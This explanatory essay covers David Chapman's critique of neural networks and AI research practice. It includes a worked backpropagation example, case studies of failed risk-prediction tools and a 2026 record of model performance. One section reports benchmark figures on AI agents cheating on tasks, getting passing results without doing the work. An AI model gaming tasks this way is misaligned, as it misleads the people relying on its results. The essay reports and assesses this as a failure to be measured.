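# David Chapman's "Gradient Dissent": a technical critique of neural networks and of AI research practice

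## What is "Gradient Dissent", and how does the training method it attacks work?

"Gradient Dissent" is a short technical work by David Chapman, published as a free online companion to his book *Better without AI*. It is about neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, chatbots such as ChatGPT and most other current AI. The title puns on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to bring its answers closer to the right ones. Chapman argues that networks trained this way are unreliable and poorly understood, that the research behind them is mostly neither science nor engineering, and that better-understood methods should replace them.

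According to *About my sites*, Chapman earned a mathematics degree and a PhD in artificial intelligence at MIT, and later founded, grew and sold a biotech informatics company. His thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), describes Sonja, a program that uses instructions while acting on what its visual system picks out. A book of the same name followed in 1991. Much AI of the 1980s relied on planning, in which a program worked out a whole sequence of actions from a symbolic description of the world before taking the first one. Chapman and Philip Agre, also at MIT, rejected that approach in a 1986 paper, arguing that abstract reasoning arises from concrete, moment-by-moment activity. Chapman has since reprinted the paper on Meaningness, his main website.

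In the book version of *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, Chapman started from the "essential connectionism" of the human brain, meaning that it consists of very many simple connected units, and argued against the idea that people think in an inner language of symbols. So his later hostility to neural networks is hard to explain as loyalty to the older symbolic AI, which he had already criticized.

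### The book and its companion

In *Better without AI*, Chapman is concerned with what he calls "moderate apocalypses", disasters on the scale of history's worst wars and oppressions, which he thinks existing or near-future AI could realistically cause. He argues that AI systems nobody understands already make major social and cultural decisions, and that people may lose the ability to make sense of the world and therefore to act. They may then become helpless, or revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive.

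He proposes seven kinds of action. The chapters that Matt Arnold reads aloud in *Fluidity*, an audiobook series of Chapman's writing, take them in turn:

- end digital surveillance
- build security into computer systems and make it mandatory
- mistrust machine learning
- investigate unsafe AI with scientific and engineering methods
- resist the ideologies that recommender systems spread
- recognize that AI is probably a net harm
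- give AI a bad public image

"Gradient Dissent" gives the technical support for the third and fourth. Chapman wrote the book for everyone, and it makes suggestions for the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organizations, funders and governments. The companion is for readers who want the case against the technology itself.

The web edition of *Better without AI* came out before the paperback. The security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended Chapman on "scary AI" in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on June 1, 2023, and the 218-page paperback from Cloud Pattern Press is dated December 29 of that year. Arnold's reading of the companion ran from July 21, 2024 to January 19, 2025, in nine episodes that total just under three hours. The text seems older than the recording, because the newest paper in the reading list for the chapter on text generators (Chapman's plain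 term for language models such as the one behind ChatGPT) dates from September 2023. Chapman was most likely judging ChatGPT in its first year and similar systems of that time, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

The argument runs in this order, going by the chapter summaries in Fluidity:

1. "Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful" lays the charges: neural networks are expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable, deceptive, data hungry and inherently limited.
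2. "Backpropaganda" takes its title from Chapman's word for misleading ways of talking about neural networks, which in his view justify building them by trial and error with no theory to guide the work.
3. "Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead" introduces the remedy, neglected investigations that could expose the risks of current systems and lead to safer ones.
4. "Run-Time Task-Relevant Algorithmic Understanding" defines the kind of knowledge those investigations should aim for.
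5. "Do AI As Science Instead" contends that few AI experiments test a hypothesis in any meaningful way.
6. "Do AI As Engineering Instead" contends that practical AI work is not engineering either, because it has no scientific understanding to rest on.
7. "Classifying Images" offers a case where understanding has succeeded: image classifiers, on Chapman's reading of the evidence, get their power from checking in parallel for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns.
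8. "Better Text Generation With Science And Engineering" traces the defects of text generators to their underlying technology and proposes quite different methods that might cure them.
9. "A Better Future, Without Backprop" closes the companion in about five minutes of audio.

The image chapter matters more to the argument than its place in the list suggests. The middle chapters demand an understanding of how trained networks do their jobs, and Chapman needs at least one example to show that this is possible, or the demand would be unreasonable. But the same example fits a little awkwardly with the word "unfixably" in the first chapter, since people can often repair a fault they understand. His solution is to learn what the network does and then replace it with a better way of doing the same thing. He hesitates even over this, and after proposing better text generators he asks, "Would that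 be good, or bad?"

### Backpropagation, worked by hand

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into a few output numbers that represent an answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". It does this through many rounds of arithmetic. In each round, the program multiplies its current numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next round. An essay from the University of Houston likens each weight to a knob that controls how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Training means finding good values for all the weights.

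Training adjusts a network's weights automatically, starting from arbitrary values and using examples whose right answers are known. A loss function expresses the gap between the network's answer and the right one as a single number. Each weight's gradient is the rate at which that number would change if the weight moved slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradients, and an optimizer such as gradient descent uses them to change the weights. The two steps often go under one name, but inDepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* distinguishes them. Chapman calls a system trained this way a "backprop network", a term that avoids suggesting a likeness to brains.

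The smallest network that shows the method has two weights in a row. It multiplies the input x by a first weight w, then multiplies the result by a second weight v, so the output is v × w × x. If x is 1, w is 2 and v is 1, the intermediate value and the output are both 2. If the right answer is 6, the network is off by 4, and the squared error is 16.

Backpropagation starts from this error and works toward the input.

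- The error is (output − 6)², so its rate of change with the output is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. A small rise in the output lowers the error by about eight times as much.
- The output is v times the intermediate value, which is 2, so a change in v moves the output twice as far. The gradient for v is −8 × 2 = −16.
- A change in w moves the intermediate value by the same amount (x is 1), and that moves the output by the same amount again (v is 1). The gradient for w is −8 × 1 × 1 = −8.

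These numbers are easy to check. If v rises from 1 to 1.01, the output becomes 2.02 and the error falls by about 0.16, to 15.84. That drop is about sixteen times the change in v.

Gradient descent now moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size chosen in advance. The new weight is the old weight minus the step size times the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, v becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and w becomes 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The same two operations, repeated from the new values, bring the output almost to the target:

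| | w | v | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| After one step | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| After two steps | 2.70 | 2.20 | 5.95 | 0.002 |

The steps have to be small because a gradient describes how the error changes only very close to the current weights. With a step size of 0.5, the first step would have changed v to 9 and w to 6, raising the output to 54 and the error from 16 to 2,304.

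Multiplying rates of change along a chain in this way is the chain rule of elementary calculus, and *Neural Networks I*, a set of Boston University course notes, introduces backpropagation as the chain rule organized on a graph of the computation. Backpropagation saves work by reusing intermediate results. The −8 at the output served for both weights, and in a large network thousands or millions of weights share such results. The naive alternative is to nudge one weight, run the whole network again, note the change in the error, and repeat for every other weight, which for a billion weights means a billion runs. A single backward pass finds all the gradients and takes about as much computation as a few runs. Many researchers came up with the idea independently, but the University of Houston essay recounts how David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated its power in 1986,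 the same year as Chapman and Agre's paper.

Multiplying by a weight w and then by a weight v is the same as multiplying once by v × w, so even a thousand such layers are equivalent to one. Real networks therefore put a nonlinearity, an operation whose graph is not a straight line, between the layers. A common one replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It would change nothing in the example, where the intermediate value, 2, is positive, but it lets networks compute new functions. If two units receive the same input, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and the zeroing rule is applied to each before the results are added, an input of 3 gives 3, and so does an input of −3. Multiplication alone cannot do this, because any chain of multiplications that turns 3 into 3 also turns −3 into −3. With enough such units, and an adjustable constant added to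 each, a network can approximate any continuous curve over a limited range as closely as desired.

These units make a network harder to understand. The input determines which units output zero, so a network with a million of them in effect applies different formulas to different inputs.

### Training time and run time

The procedure adjusts the weights during training time, and people use the finished network at run time. At run time the network computes outputs from inputs with its weights fixed. There is no right answer to compare the outputs with, and backpropagation is not used. A chatbot can repeat a user's name ten minutes into a conversation because the earlier part of the conversation is included in its input; its weights normally have not changed. When a company trains a model further on new data, that is another period of training time, and it produces a different network.

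In the two-weight network, both training and run time are easy to follow. With further training, the weights settle at about 2.71 and 2.21, and at run time the network multiplies its input by 6. Even in this simple case, the individual weights are not very informative. The pairs 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, would do exactly the same job, and training from other starting values would have produced a different pair. A perfect training score also doesn't show that the network does what its makers wanted. Their only example was that 1 should give 6, so the training error is zero whether they meant "multiply by six" or "add five". Given a 2, the trained network outputs 12, which is correct if they meant "multiply by six" but should be 7 if they meant "add five".

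With billions of weights and nonlinearities throughout, training still uses the same calculus, and a patient student could check any single update by hand. Anyone who has the weights can also print every one of them and every intermediate value at run time. But researchers lack a description at a level between the individual multiplications and the finished answer, one that would show which features of the photograph the network uses, and in what order and combination, to arrive at "cat". This question hardly came up in older statistics. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes AI systems, contrasts classical models, which were small and had the structure their makers gave them, with today's models, which start out large and unorganized and acquire structure during training. Because researchers did not design that structure, they have to discover it, and they have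 begun to identify parts of it.

Algorithmic understanding means knowing what computation a trained network performs at run time to do a particular task. Chapman (2024), in *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead*, calls it the type of understanding most relevant to AI safety, and thinks researchers have little of it because they have neglected to look. In his view, they have studied training time instead and have mostly treated the network as a black box, varying its inputs and measuring its outputs. He grants that the best of this work is excellent science, but complains that it mainly tests hypotheses with no bearing on the concerns of users or society. The distinction between training time and run time probably matters to him because a hospital or bank that relies on a network uses it only at run time.

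One can accept Chapman's distinction without ranking its two sides as sharply as he does. *You Are What You Eat* argues that aligning AI (getting it to act as people intend) requires understanding how data shapes a model's structure and its behavior on new inputs, which partly conflicts with his ranking. On that view, studying training is one way to understand how a network works at run time. The toy network gives this view some support. Its weights alone show that it multiplies by 6, but explaining why it gives 12 where someone expected 7 requires going back to the single example that trained it.

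## Why does Chapman call neural networks unreliable and deceptive, and has the record borne that out?

"Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful", the first chapter of the companion, makes six charges against neural networks, which Arnold and Chapman (2024), in *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2*, summarize as "In short: they are bad." Some of the charges can be true while others are false, since a network can be expensive but accurate, and one that nobody understands may work well for years. Some have also held up much better than others.

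### Cost, data and understanding

The charges that networks are expensive and data hungry have a common cause. A statistician who already knows which facts matter can build a small model around them and fit it with little data and computing, though the model stops improving if the statistician left out something important. A neural network starts without those choices built in. It can pick up patterns that no expert listed, but it has to learn from examples what the expert would have supplied. In the two-weight network, a second example would have been enough to distinguish "multiply by six" from "add five". A network with billions of weights could compute far more functions, so it usually takes many more examples to rule out the unwanted ones.

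Whether this is worth the money depends on what the networks can do. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, a 2018 essay on Meaningness, Chapman asked whether networks that seemed to be learning to translate Mandarin were just storing pairs of short word sequences in a lookup table. If so, he wrote, a network would be a "sadly expensive and unreliable" way to do it. The comparison no longer fits the best systems, because they can prove theorems that nobody has proved before, and a lookup table could not contain those proofs. They are still expensive, though. Martin Fowler, a software developer, summarizes a 2026 analysis of language-model prices which found that customers who pay by use roughly cover the running costs, while companies subsidize flat-rate subscriptions. The analysis leaves out the cost of training.

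Neural networks also still need a lot of data. Powell (2025), in *How to train your neural net*, a set of notes for mathematics students, describes the data sets as "colossal". Chapman's reading list on text generators does include an attempt to use less data, *TinyStories*, in which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small models on simple children's stories to write coherent English. But they used large language models to write the stories, so their method still depended on the data that others had used to train the large models.

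Chapman's least disputed charge is that researchers understand neural networks poorly. Powell opens by remarking that "predictive ability has exceeded theoretical understanding". The blogger kripken (2026) points out that enough simple units can in principle run any algorithm, but scientists are still working out which algorithm a given network runs. AI has begun to help. Fowler mentions work by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could identify from a network's raw weights what the network had been trained to do, though this is still far from knowing how the network does it.

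### "Unfixably unreliable"

In the main book, Chapman calls the technologies behind current AI "inherently, unfixably unreliable" and wants people to avoid, regulate and replace them, according to Fluidity's summary of the chapter "Mistrust Machine Learning". For examples, the companion refers readers to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan.

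Their first case is a tool that Toronto used to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming. The developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Even a true accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure. If the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100, a tool that predicts safe water every day is right 90% of the time and misses every dangerous day. City officials never checked the tool's performance over the summer.

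Epic, a hospital software company, released a model in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors had already diagnosed the patients who received them, but Epic counted such cases as successful predictions. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused 30,000 parents of benefit fraud using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. They used it for over six years.

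The "bait and switch" of the title refers to how vendors treat human oversight. They sell a tool on the promise that it will replace staff, and when it fails they point to fine print that requires a person to make the final decision. Toronto's officials also gave this defense but didn't say how often anybody had overruled the tool.

These failures are bad, but they only partly support Chapman's case against neural networks. Epic's sepsis model was not a neural network but a logistic regression, a classical statistical formula with one weight per input. Counting already diagnosed patients as successes would make any kind of model look better than it is. Narayanan doesn't criticize all AI, either. He told MIT Sloan that generative AI is useful to "basically every knowledge worker".

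A case from Kapoor and Narayanan's later book, *AI Snake Oil*, bears more directly on neural networks. Vij, who reviewed the book, singles out a model of pneumonia outcomes that rated asthma patients as low risk and would have sent them home early. In the hospital records, asthma patients with pneumonia had died less often because doctors had rushed them into intensive care. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to low risk. They had also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see. Bad correlations can turn up in any kind of model, but they are harder to find in a neural network.

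No list of failures can show that neural networks are "unfixably" unreliable. The word might mean that error rates will stay too high for serious use, which later results can test, or that nobody can guarantee how a network will behave on new inputs. New Lines Institute (2026), a policy think tank, makes the second complaint in a report on safety-critical systems, saying that complex machine-learning models come with no guarantees on their performance. Better average scores don't solve that problem for an aircraft maker, who has to know what the rare failures look like. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out a research agenda on the subject, which suggests that the engineering is unfinished but doesn't show that it's impossible.

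### How a network can deceive without intending to

A reader called Anonymous Function complained that the companion to Chapman's book ascribes "deceptive cunning" to mathematics, after chavenet (2025) recommended the book on the discussion site MetaFilter in *Moderate apocalypses*. The objection is fair if deception requires a mind, but people also use the word for things that reliably produce false beliefs. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, the software engineer aphyr (2026) says that language models lie constantly, though they have no intentions, and that a bicycle computer can lie in the same sense. He once watched a speaker present a quotation and an article under his name, both of which a language model had made up.

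Networks are especially prone to this because training rewards right answers however the network reaches them. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), an article for young readers, describes a network that identifies animals in photographs by the background and another that diagnoses patients from hospital tags instead of their data. The answers are right on familiar data, so people assume that the network recognizes animals or diseases and rely on it where the shortcut fails.

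Chapman's account of deception in the Meaningness essay mainly concerns demonstrations. He asks readers to imagine a 1950s television advertisement for a dishwasher, seen by someone who has never heard of one. A mother frowns at a pile of dirty dishes, then the picture cuts to her smiling at a clean stack. The viewer might well imagine a two-armed robot standing at the sink, and conclude that it could also make the bed. The advertisement contains no false statement, but it leaves out how the machine works, including that a person still has to load the dishes, which would be the hardest part for a robot.

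Chapman thinks the people fooled by AI often include the researchers themselves. His example is SHRDLU, a program with which Terry Winograd held a strikingly fluent conversation in a 1970 demonstration. Winograd had been honest about the program, but by 1986 he had come to believe that it only appeared to understand and that he had misled himself and the field.

The companion's first chapter also links to two videos of "latent space walks", which show how easily people make this mistake. A generative image model turns a list of numbers into a picture. To make a walk, someone picks a few lists that give good pictures, calculates evenly spaced lists between them, and has the model draw a picture for each. With lists of only two numbers, the point halfway between (0, 4) and (10, 0) is (5, 2). Shown in order, the pictures flow smoothly into one another, which can make the model seem to understand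 what it is drawing. O'Reilly's *Finding meaning in generative adversarial networks* treats the variety of handwritten digits a network draws as evidence for "the depth of its understanding". Fabian Offert gave Diffractions Collective a more modest description, calling such models "engines of interpolation" that turn a collection of separate images into a continuous space and supply the images in between. Someone who thinks of the model this way will expect much less from it far from its training images.

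### "Backpropaganda" and the brain

Chapman (2024) grants that trial and error has produced amazing systems, but he blames misleading talk for keeping AI builders reliant on it. The subtitle of "Backpropaganda", "Anti-Rational Neuro-Mythology", indicates the kind of talk he means.

The Meaningness essay contains an early version of the argument, written as an imaginary conversation between a skeptic and a researcher. The researcher says neural networks are promising because they work like human brains. When the skeptic objects that nobody can explain why the networks work, the researcher replies that nobody can explain brains either, and brains work fine. Trying harder to find out would probably be useless, the researcher adds, because brains are holistic and can't be understood through analysis. The skeptic has heard of people who did analyze particular networks and found something boring,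 such as comparing each new case with the most similar stored ones. The researcher falls back on a theorem that neural networks, like brains, can perform any computation. The skeptic points out that a phone can too, and the researcher answers that phones aren't like brains.

Chapman admits that this may be a comic exaggeration, but it identifies a real flaw. The comparison is a reason to expect success only if networks and brains work alike, and an excuse for ignorance only if nobody knows how either works. But someone who doesn't know how either works has no grounds for saying that they work alike. The theorem doesn't help, because it concerns what some network could compute with the right weights, not what a particular trained network does.

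Chapman traces the likeness between neural networks and brains to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simple model of the neuron that was reasonable biology for its time. AI researchers then added features for computational reasons, most importantly backpropagation, while neuroscientists found that real neurons are far more complicated. Voices of VR's *Socratic dialogue on the future of AI XR round 2* describes a talk in which the linguist Emily Bender makes a related point. She says neuroscientists use and debate the metaphor that the brain is a computer, but she considers the claim that "the computer is a brain" to be public relations.

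Chapman writes that backpropagation doesn't seem plausible in brains, but that nobody can rule it out while so little is known about them. The main difficulty already appears in the two-weight network, where calculating the gradient for the first weight, w, required multiplying the error signal by the second weight, v. In a brain, the first connection would somehow need to receive the strength of a later connection, but signals cross most synapses, the junctions between neurons, in only one direction. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the exact strength may be unnecessary. In the two-weight network, replacing v, which was 1, with a fixed guess of 0.5 changes the gradient for w from −8 to −4, and w still moves in the right direction. In larger networks even random numbers can work, because the forward weights become roughly aligned with them during training. Later researchers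 found that this method works much less well on difficult image tasks.

So the question is open, and specialists lean different ways. Peter Stratton, who spent about ten years at the Queensland Brain Institute, stresses in Brain Inspired's *Synthesize Neural Principles* how different biological computation is from standard artificial networks. Blake Richards, who discusses backpropagation and the brain in SuperDataScience's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)*, has worked on how real neurons might approximate backpropagation. Mikail Khona, an MIT graduate student quoted in Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*, takes a middle position, that networks can give brain-like solutions if researchers build in the correct constraints. If so, much of the resemblance comes from those constraints.

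Chapman is right that the comparison with brains is a poor excuse. But a network could work nothing like a brain and still do its job, so judging its performance requires separate evidence.

### The record in late 2026

Chapman's charge that networks are inherently limited has fared worst. In 2018 he thought there was significantly less to the spectacular demonstrations of the time "than meets the eye". The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding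 AI (November 2026) described the proof, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, so the network didn't do this alone, but it's hard to name a limit that would matter to users and still allow such a result.

A defender of Chapman could reply that these are no longer the systems he criticized, because language models now write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The change matters because one pass through a network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, and a model that reads the steps it has written can make many passes. The programmer antirez dismisses critics who use this change to explain away their earlier claims, writing, "It is still the same architecture". Developers also still train these models by backpropagation, which Chapman blames for the networks'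 faults.

Results on ordinary work are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This sixteenfold rise in about a year suggests that the early score didn't reflect an inherent ceiling, but Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on most projects. Some of those failures come from lack of ability and others from lack of care, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

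The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) provides a measure closer to Chapman's complaint. It records how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The last column below is calculated from its figures, on the rough assumption that the same rate applies independently to every task in someone's ordinary work.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in 10 tasks |
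|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% |

The spread in rates is evidence against the stronger sense of "unfixably." All five models are backprop networks, yet the rates for two of Google's differ by a factor of nearly eight, so backprop doesn't determine the rate. But even at 0.8%, a user who assigns 100 tasks has a better than even chance of at least one cheat, which someone then has to find. An agent that gets a passing result without doing the job is also deceptive, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

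### Does a proof checker answer the charge or concede it?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The community that uses Lean and its mathematics library ran several independent checks and certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so nobody had to take Claude's word for it. Chapman is still right about the network on its own, because no mathematician would have accepted 17 million unread lines from it on trust. But the case refutes the further claim that people can't get reliable results out of an unreliable network. Suppose a network finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, and the checker rejects the other 99. On average the user pays for 100 attempts to get a correct proof. The network's unreliability makes the proof more expensive, which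 is usually a less serious problem than being unable to trust it.

This works only where a check exists that people trust more than the network. A proof checker confirms only the statement it is given, so people still have to make sure the statement means what they intended. Ordinary software usually relies on weaker checks. The programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Sumner attributes his confidence in the million added lines to a test suite with a million assertions, adversarial code review, and repairs to the process whenever something went wrong. Each test tries a particular case, so code can pass them all and still contain a bug.

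For many of the uses that worry Chapman, the check is missing or people have discarded it. Toronto already had a good one, a daily test of the water for bacteria, which was more accurate than the AI tool. The problem is harder in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the county uses a tool to predict which children are at risk of maltreatment, and so which families social workers should investigate. If social workers remove a child from home, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise, and advances in theorem proving don't help with that.

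### Readers' replies, and Chapman since

Another MetaFilter reader, ftrtts, thought that Chapman gave AI too much credit by calling it powerful, since it was merely "an impressive demo". AI's work in mathematics in 2026 has made that judgment out of date. Anonymous Function accepted much of the argument but guessed that Chapman was angry because neural networks had beaten the technology he worked on in the 1980s. Chapman's early break with symbolic AI counts against that guess. Klangklangston found the book plausible until it reached subjects he knew, and said that it "wildly underestimates how adaptable humans are". His examples were ideology and recommender systems, so his criticism applies more to the book's disaster scenarios than to "Gradient Dissent".

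Chapman doesn't seem to have revised "Gradient Dissent" in response to any of this, or to the results of 2026. The recording of its chapter on text generators that Fluidity released in January 2025 still describes their defects as "inherent in their underlying technology". But the text is probably older than the recording, so it is weak evidence of what he thought by then.

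## Why does Chapman say AI research is neither science nor engineering?

Chapman blames unreliable networks partly on the way researchers work. He had already made that complaint several years before the companion, in his Meaningness essay on evaluating progress in AI. Fluidity dates the essay to 2017, but a closing note by Chapman suggests the summer of 2018. He writes that he posted it a week before a very similar paper came out, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* by Lipton and Steinhardt, which is dated July 2018.

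Chapman's main idea in the essay is that AI has no standard of progress of its own and borrows standards from six fields: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle (impressive demonstrations). He compares AI to a wolpertinger, a creature of Bavarian folklore made of parts from different animals. The borrowed standards often conflict. For example, a proof that a learning method eventually reaches the right answer can be good mathematics, but Chapman considers it worthless as AI if the method would still be far off after a trillion years on 10¹⁰⁰ processors. He thinks AI got its most interesting questions from philosophy, along with a bad habit of arguing for intuitions instead of testing them.

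### A score without a hypothesis

Chapman's most serious complaint is that AI research is not science. A typical AI paper, he writes, amounts to "We applied an architecture of class X to a task in class Y", followed by the percentage of correct answers. He compares this to noting that today's squid is bigger than the last one. A scientist would propose an explanation, such as that cold water makes deep-sea animals grow large by lengthening their lives. This explanation also applies to squid that nobody has caught yet, so it could turn out to be wrong.

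AI researchers have less excuse than most scientists for skipping careful tests, because they can repeat their experiments exactly and control every condition. Chapman had also seen researchers in the older symbolic AI run a program on three small inputs and then make large claims about the mind. They put off serious tests for decades, and their theories failed when tested. He says of their work that "nearly all of it was false", borrowing the philosopher A. J. Ayer's verdict on logical positivism, the movement of Ayer's youth.

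A reading test can show what Chapman is asking for. Suppose researchers add a memory to a network that answers questions about news articles, and its benchmark score rises from 70% to 73%. They say the memory helps the network connect facts from different sentences. But they also tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the step size, for the new network, and left the old one on its default settings. To separate the two changes, they have to train four versions. With fictional scores, the result might look like this:

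| | Default settings | Best of 50 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the memory | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| With the memory | 70.4% | 73.0% |

The tuning adds 2.6 points. The memory adds only 0.4, which may be due to chance, because each training run starts from different random weights and scores vary from run to run. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 points, the researchers need about 13 runs of each version for a gap of 0.4 to be twice its standard error (0.5 × √(2/13) ≈ 0.2).

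Even a solid gain of 0.4 wouldn't confirm the explanation, because the memory gives the network extra weights, which could account for the gain. The researchers should therefore also train a version with the same number of extra weights somewhere else. They can also check whether the memory helps on questions that require several sentences and makes no difference on the rest, as it should if their explanation is right.

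Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of one real benchmark of this kind that gives part of the answer without any training. A single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required more than one. The remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. Connecting sentences could therefore add about 2 points at most.

The tuning problem is real too. Lipton and Steinhardt report that Melis and colleagues found that a series of gains credited to complicated new designs came from better tuning. When they tuned every design equally, the best scores went to the LSTM, a network for sequences that had hardly changed since 1997.

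The four versions above, at 13 runs each, take 52 training runs. That is reasonable for a small network but unaffordable for a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts to see which ones matter, can be impractical, and that a method can sometimes be understood without them. Chapman also accepts that some projects won't run every control, but he complains that the field as a whole doesn't run the missing ones.

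AI has since made some of this checking easy. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, says it is now trivial to have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replicate a paper's analysis and then vary it, by which she means multiverse analysis, or repeating a calculation under every reasonable choice the researchers could have made. According to Fluidity, Chapman doubts in the main part of his book that automating experiments would speed up scientific progress. His doubt seems less warranted for AI research, where the object of study is itself a program. But rerunning an analysis costs far less than retraining a large model, so the most important systems are still the hardest to check.

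### The comparison with psychology

In the 2010s psychologists found that many of their published results could not be reproduced. Chapman lists the practices that led to this replication crisis, including dramatic theories, interpretations invented after the fact, unpublished failures and missing controls. In the Meaningness essay he judges them about as common in AI as they had been in social psychology a decade earlier, and he expects many supposed AI results to be false. He blames the field's norms rather than individual scientists, who copy what they see successful colleagues do. Psychologists had begun to reform their norms, and he wanted AI researchers to learn from them.

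*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* gives a more favorable account of AI. Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, has a spotty record of fixing psychology's problems. But people who develop machine-learning methods have already become more careful, partly through reproducibility challenges and partly through the common task method, in which everybody works on the same data and is scored the same way. The article's greater concern is with fields such as medicine and psychology, where researchers use machine learning without having adopted these habits.

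This is awkward for Chapman, because the common task method is more or less the benchmark competition he says encourages "atheoretical tinkering". But I think the two accounts are compatible if we distinguish scores from explanations.

Two teams that run the same network on the same test will usually get the same score, so a reported score of 73% is probably correct. In psychology, by contrast, the reported effect often could not be found. AI researchers are more likely to be wrong about why the score went up.

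Most of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples are of this kind. They describe four faults:

- **Speculation presented as explanation.** The paper that introduced batch normalization, a way of rescaling a network's intermediate values during training, credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift". It never defined the term precisely enough to test, but later authors repeated the explanation as a well-known fact.
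- **Failure to identify what caused a gain,** as with the tuning that Melis and colleagues uncovered.
- **Mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies.** The paper on Adam, a popular optimizer, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the ones Adam was meant for. The proof later turned out to be wrong, though Adam works well in practice.
- **Misleading language.** One paper claimed "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer, but its network had only sorted images similar to those in its training data. Dermatologists have to cope with whatever comes through the door.

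Chapman recommends the paper, but its conclusions are milder than his. Lipton and Steinhardt include their own work among the bad examples, credit the field's strength to a large body of rigorous research, and say reproducibility standards have risen a great deal. They also chose their examples to illustrate the faults, so the examples can't show how common the faults are. In *Do AI As Science Instead* (2024), Chapman claims that few AI experiments are meaningful tests of a hypothesis. That is a claim about proportions, so settling it would require a count of papers.

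In the same chapter, Chapman complains that even the best AI science mostly tests hypotheses irrelevant to users and society. Research on scaling laws is a partial example. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant percentage with each tenfold increase in training computation. This precise hypothesis has survived many tests, but it doesn't help a nurse judge whether a chatbot has given the right dose. Still, "irrelevant" is too strong, since companies built larger models in large part because they expected performance to keep improving with size.

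### Engineering, alchemy and steam engines

AI researchers who admit that they aren't doing science often say they are doing engineering. In the Meaningness essay, Chapman says that engineers apply well-characterized methods to well-characterized practical problems and get well-characterized solutions. He finds that AI work meets each of these three criteria only sometimes. Few of its methods are well understood, researchers tend to work on toy problems, and companies tend to work on messes that nobody has defined. A company may know that its advertisements get 0.73% more clicks, but if it doesn't know why, the gain could vanish tomorrow.

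This verdict is partly true by definition. Chapman observes that people stop calling a method AI once engineers understand it well enough to use it routinely. Hash tables, now a standard way of storing and finding data, were once an advanced AI technique. If "AI" covers only methods that nobody understands yet, it can't be engineering, even when engineers later adopt those methods.

*Do AI As Engineering Instead* (2024) argues that engineering has to rest on scientific understanding, and that argument doesn't depend on the name. It is a stricter demand than the one in Chapman's essay, because people can characterize a thing well without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, yet they knew a fair amount about doses and side effects.

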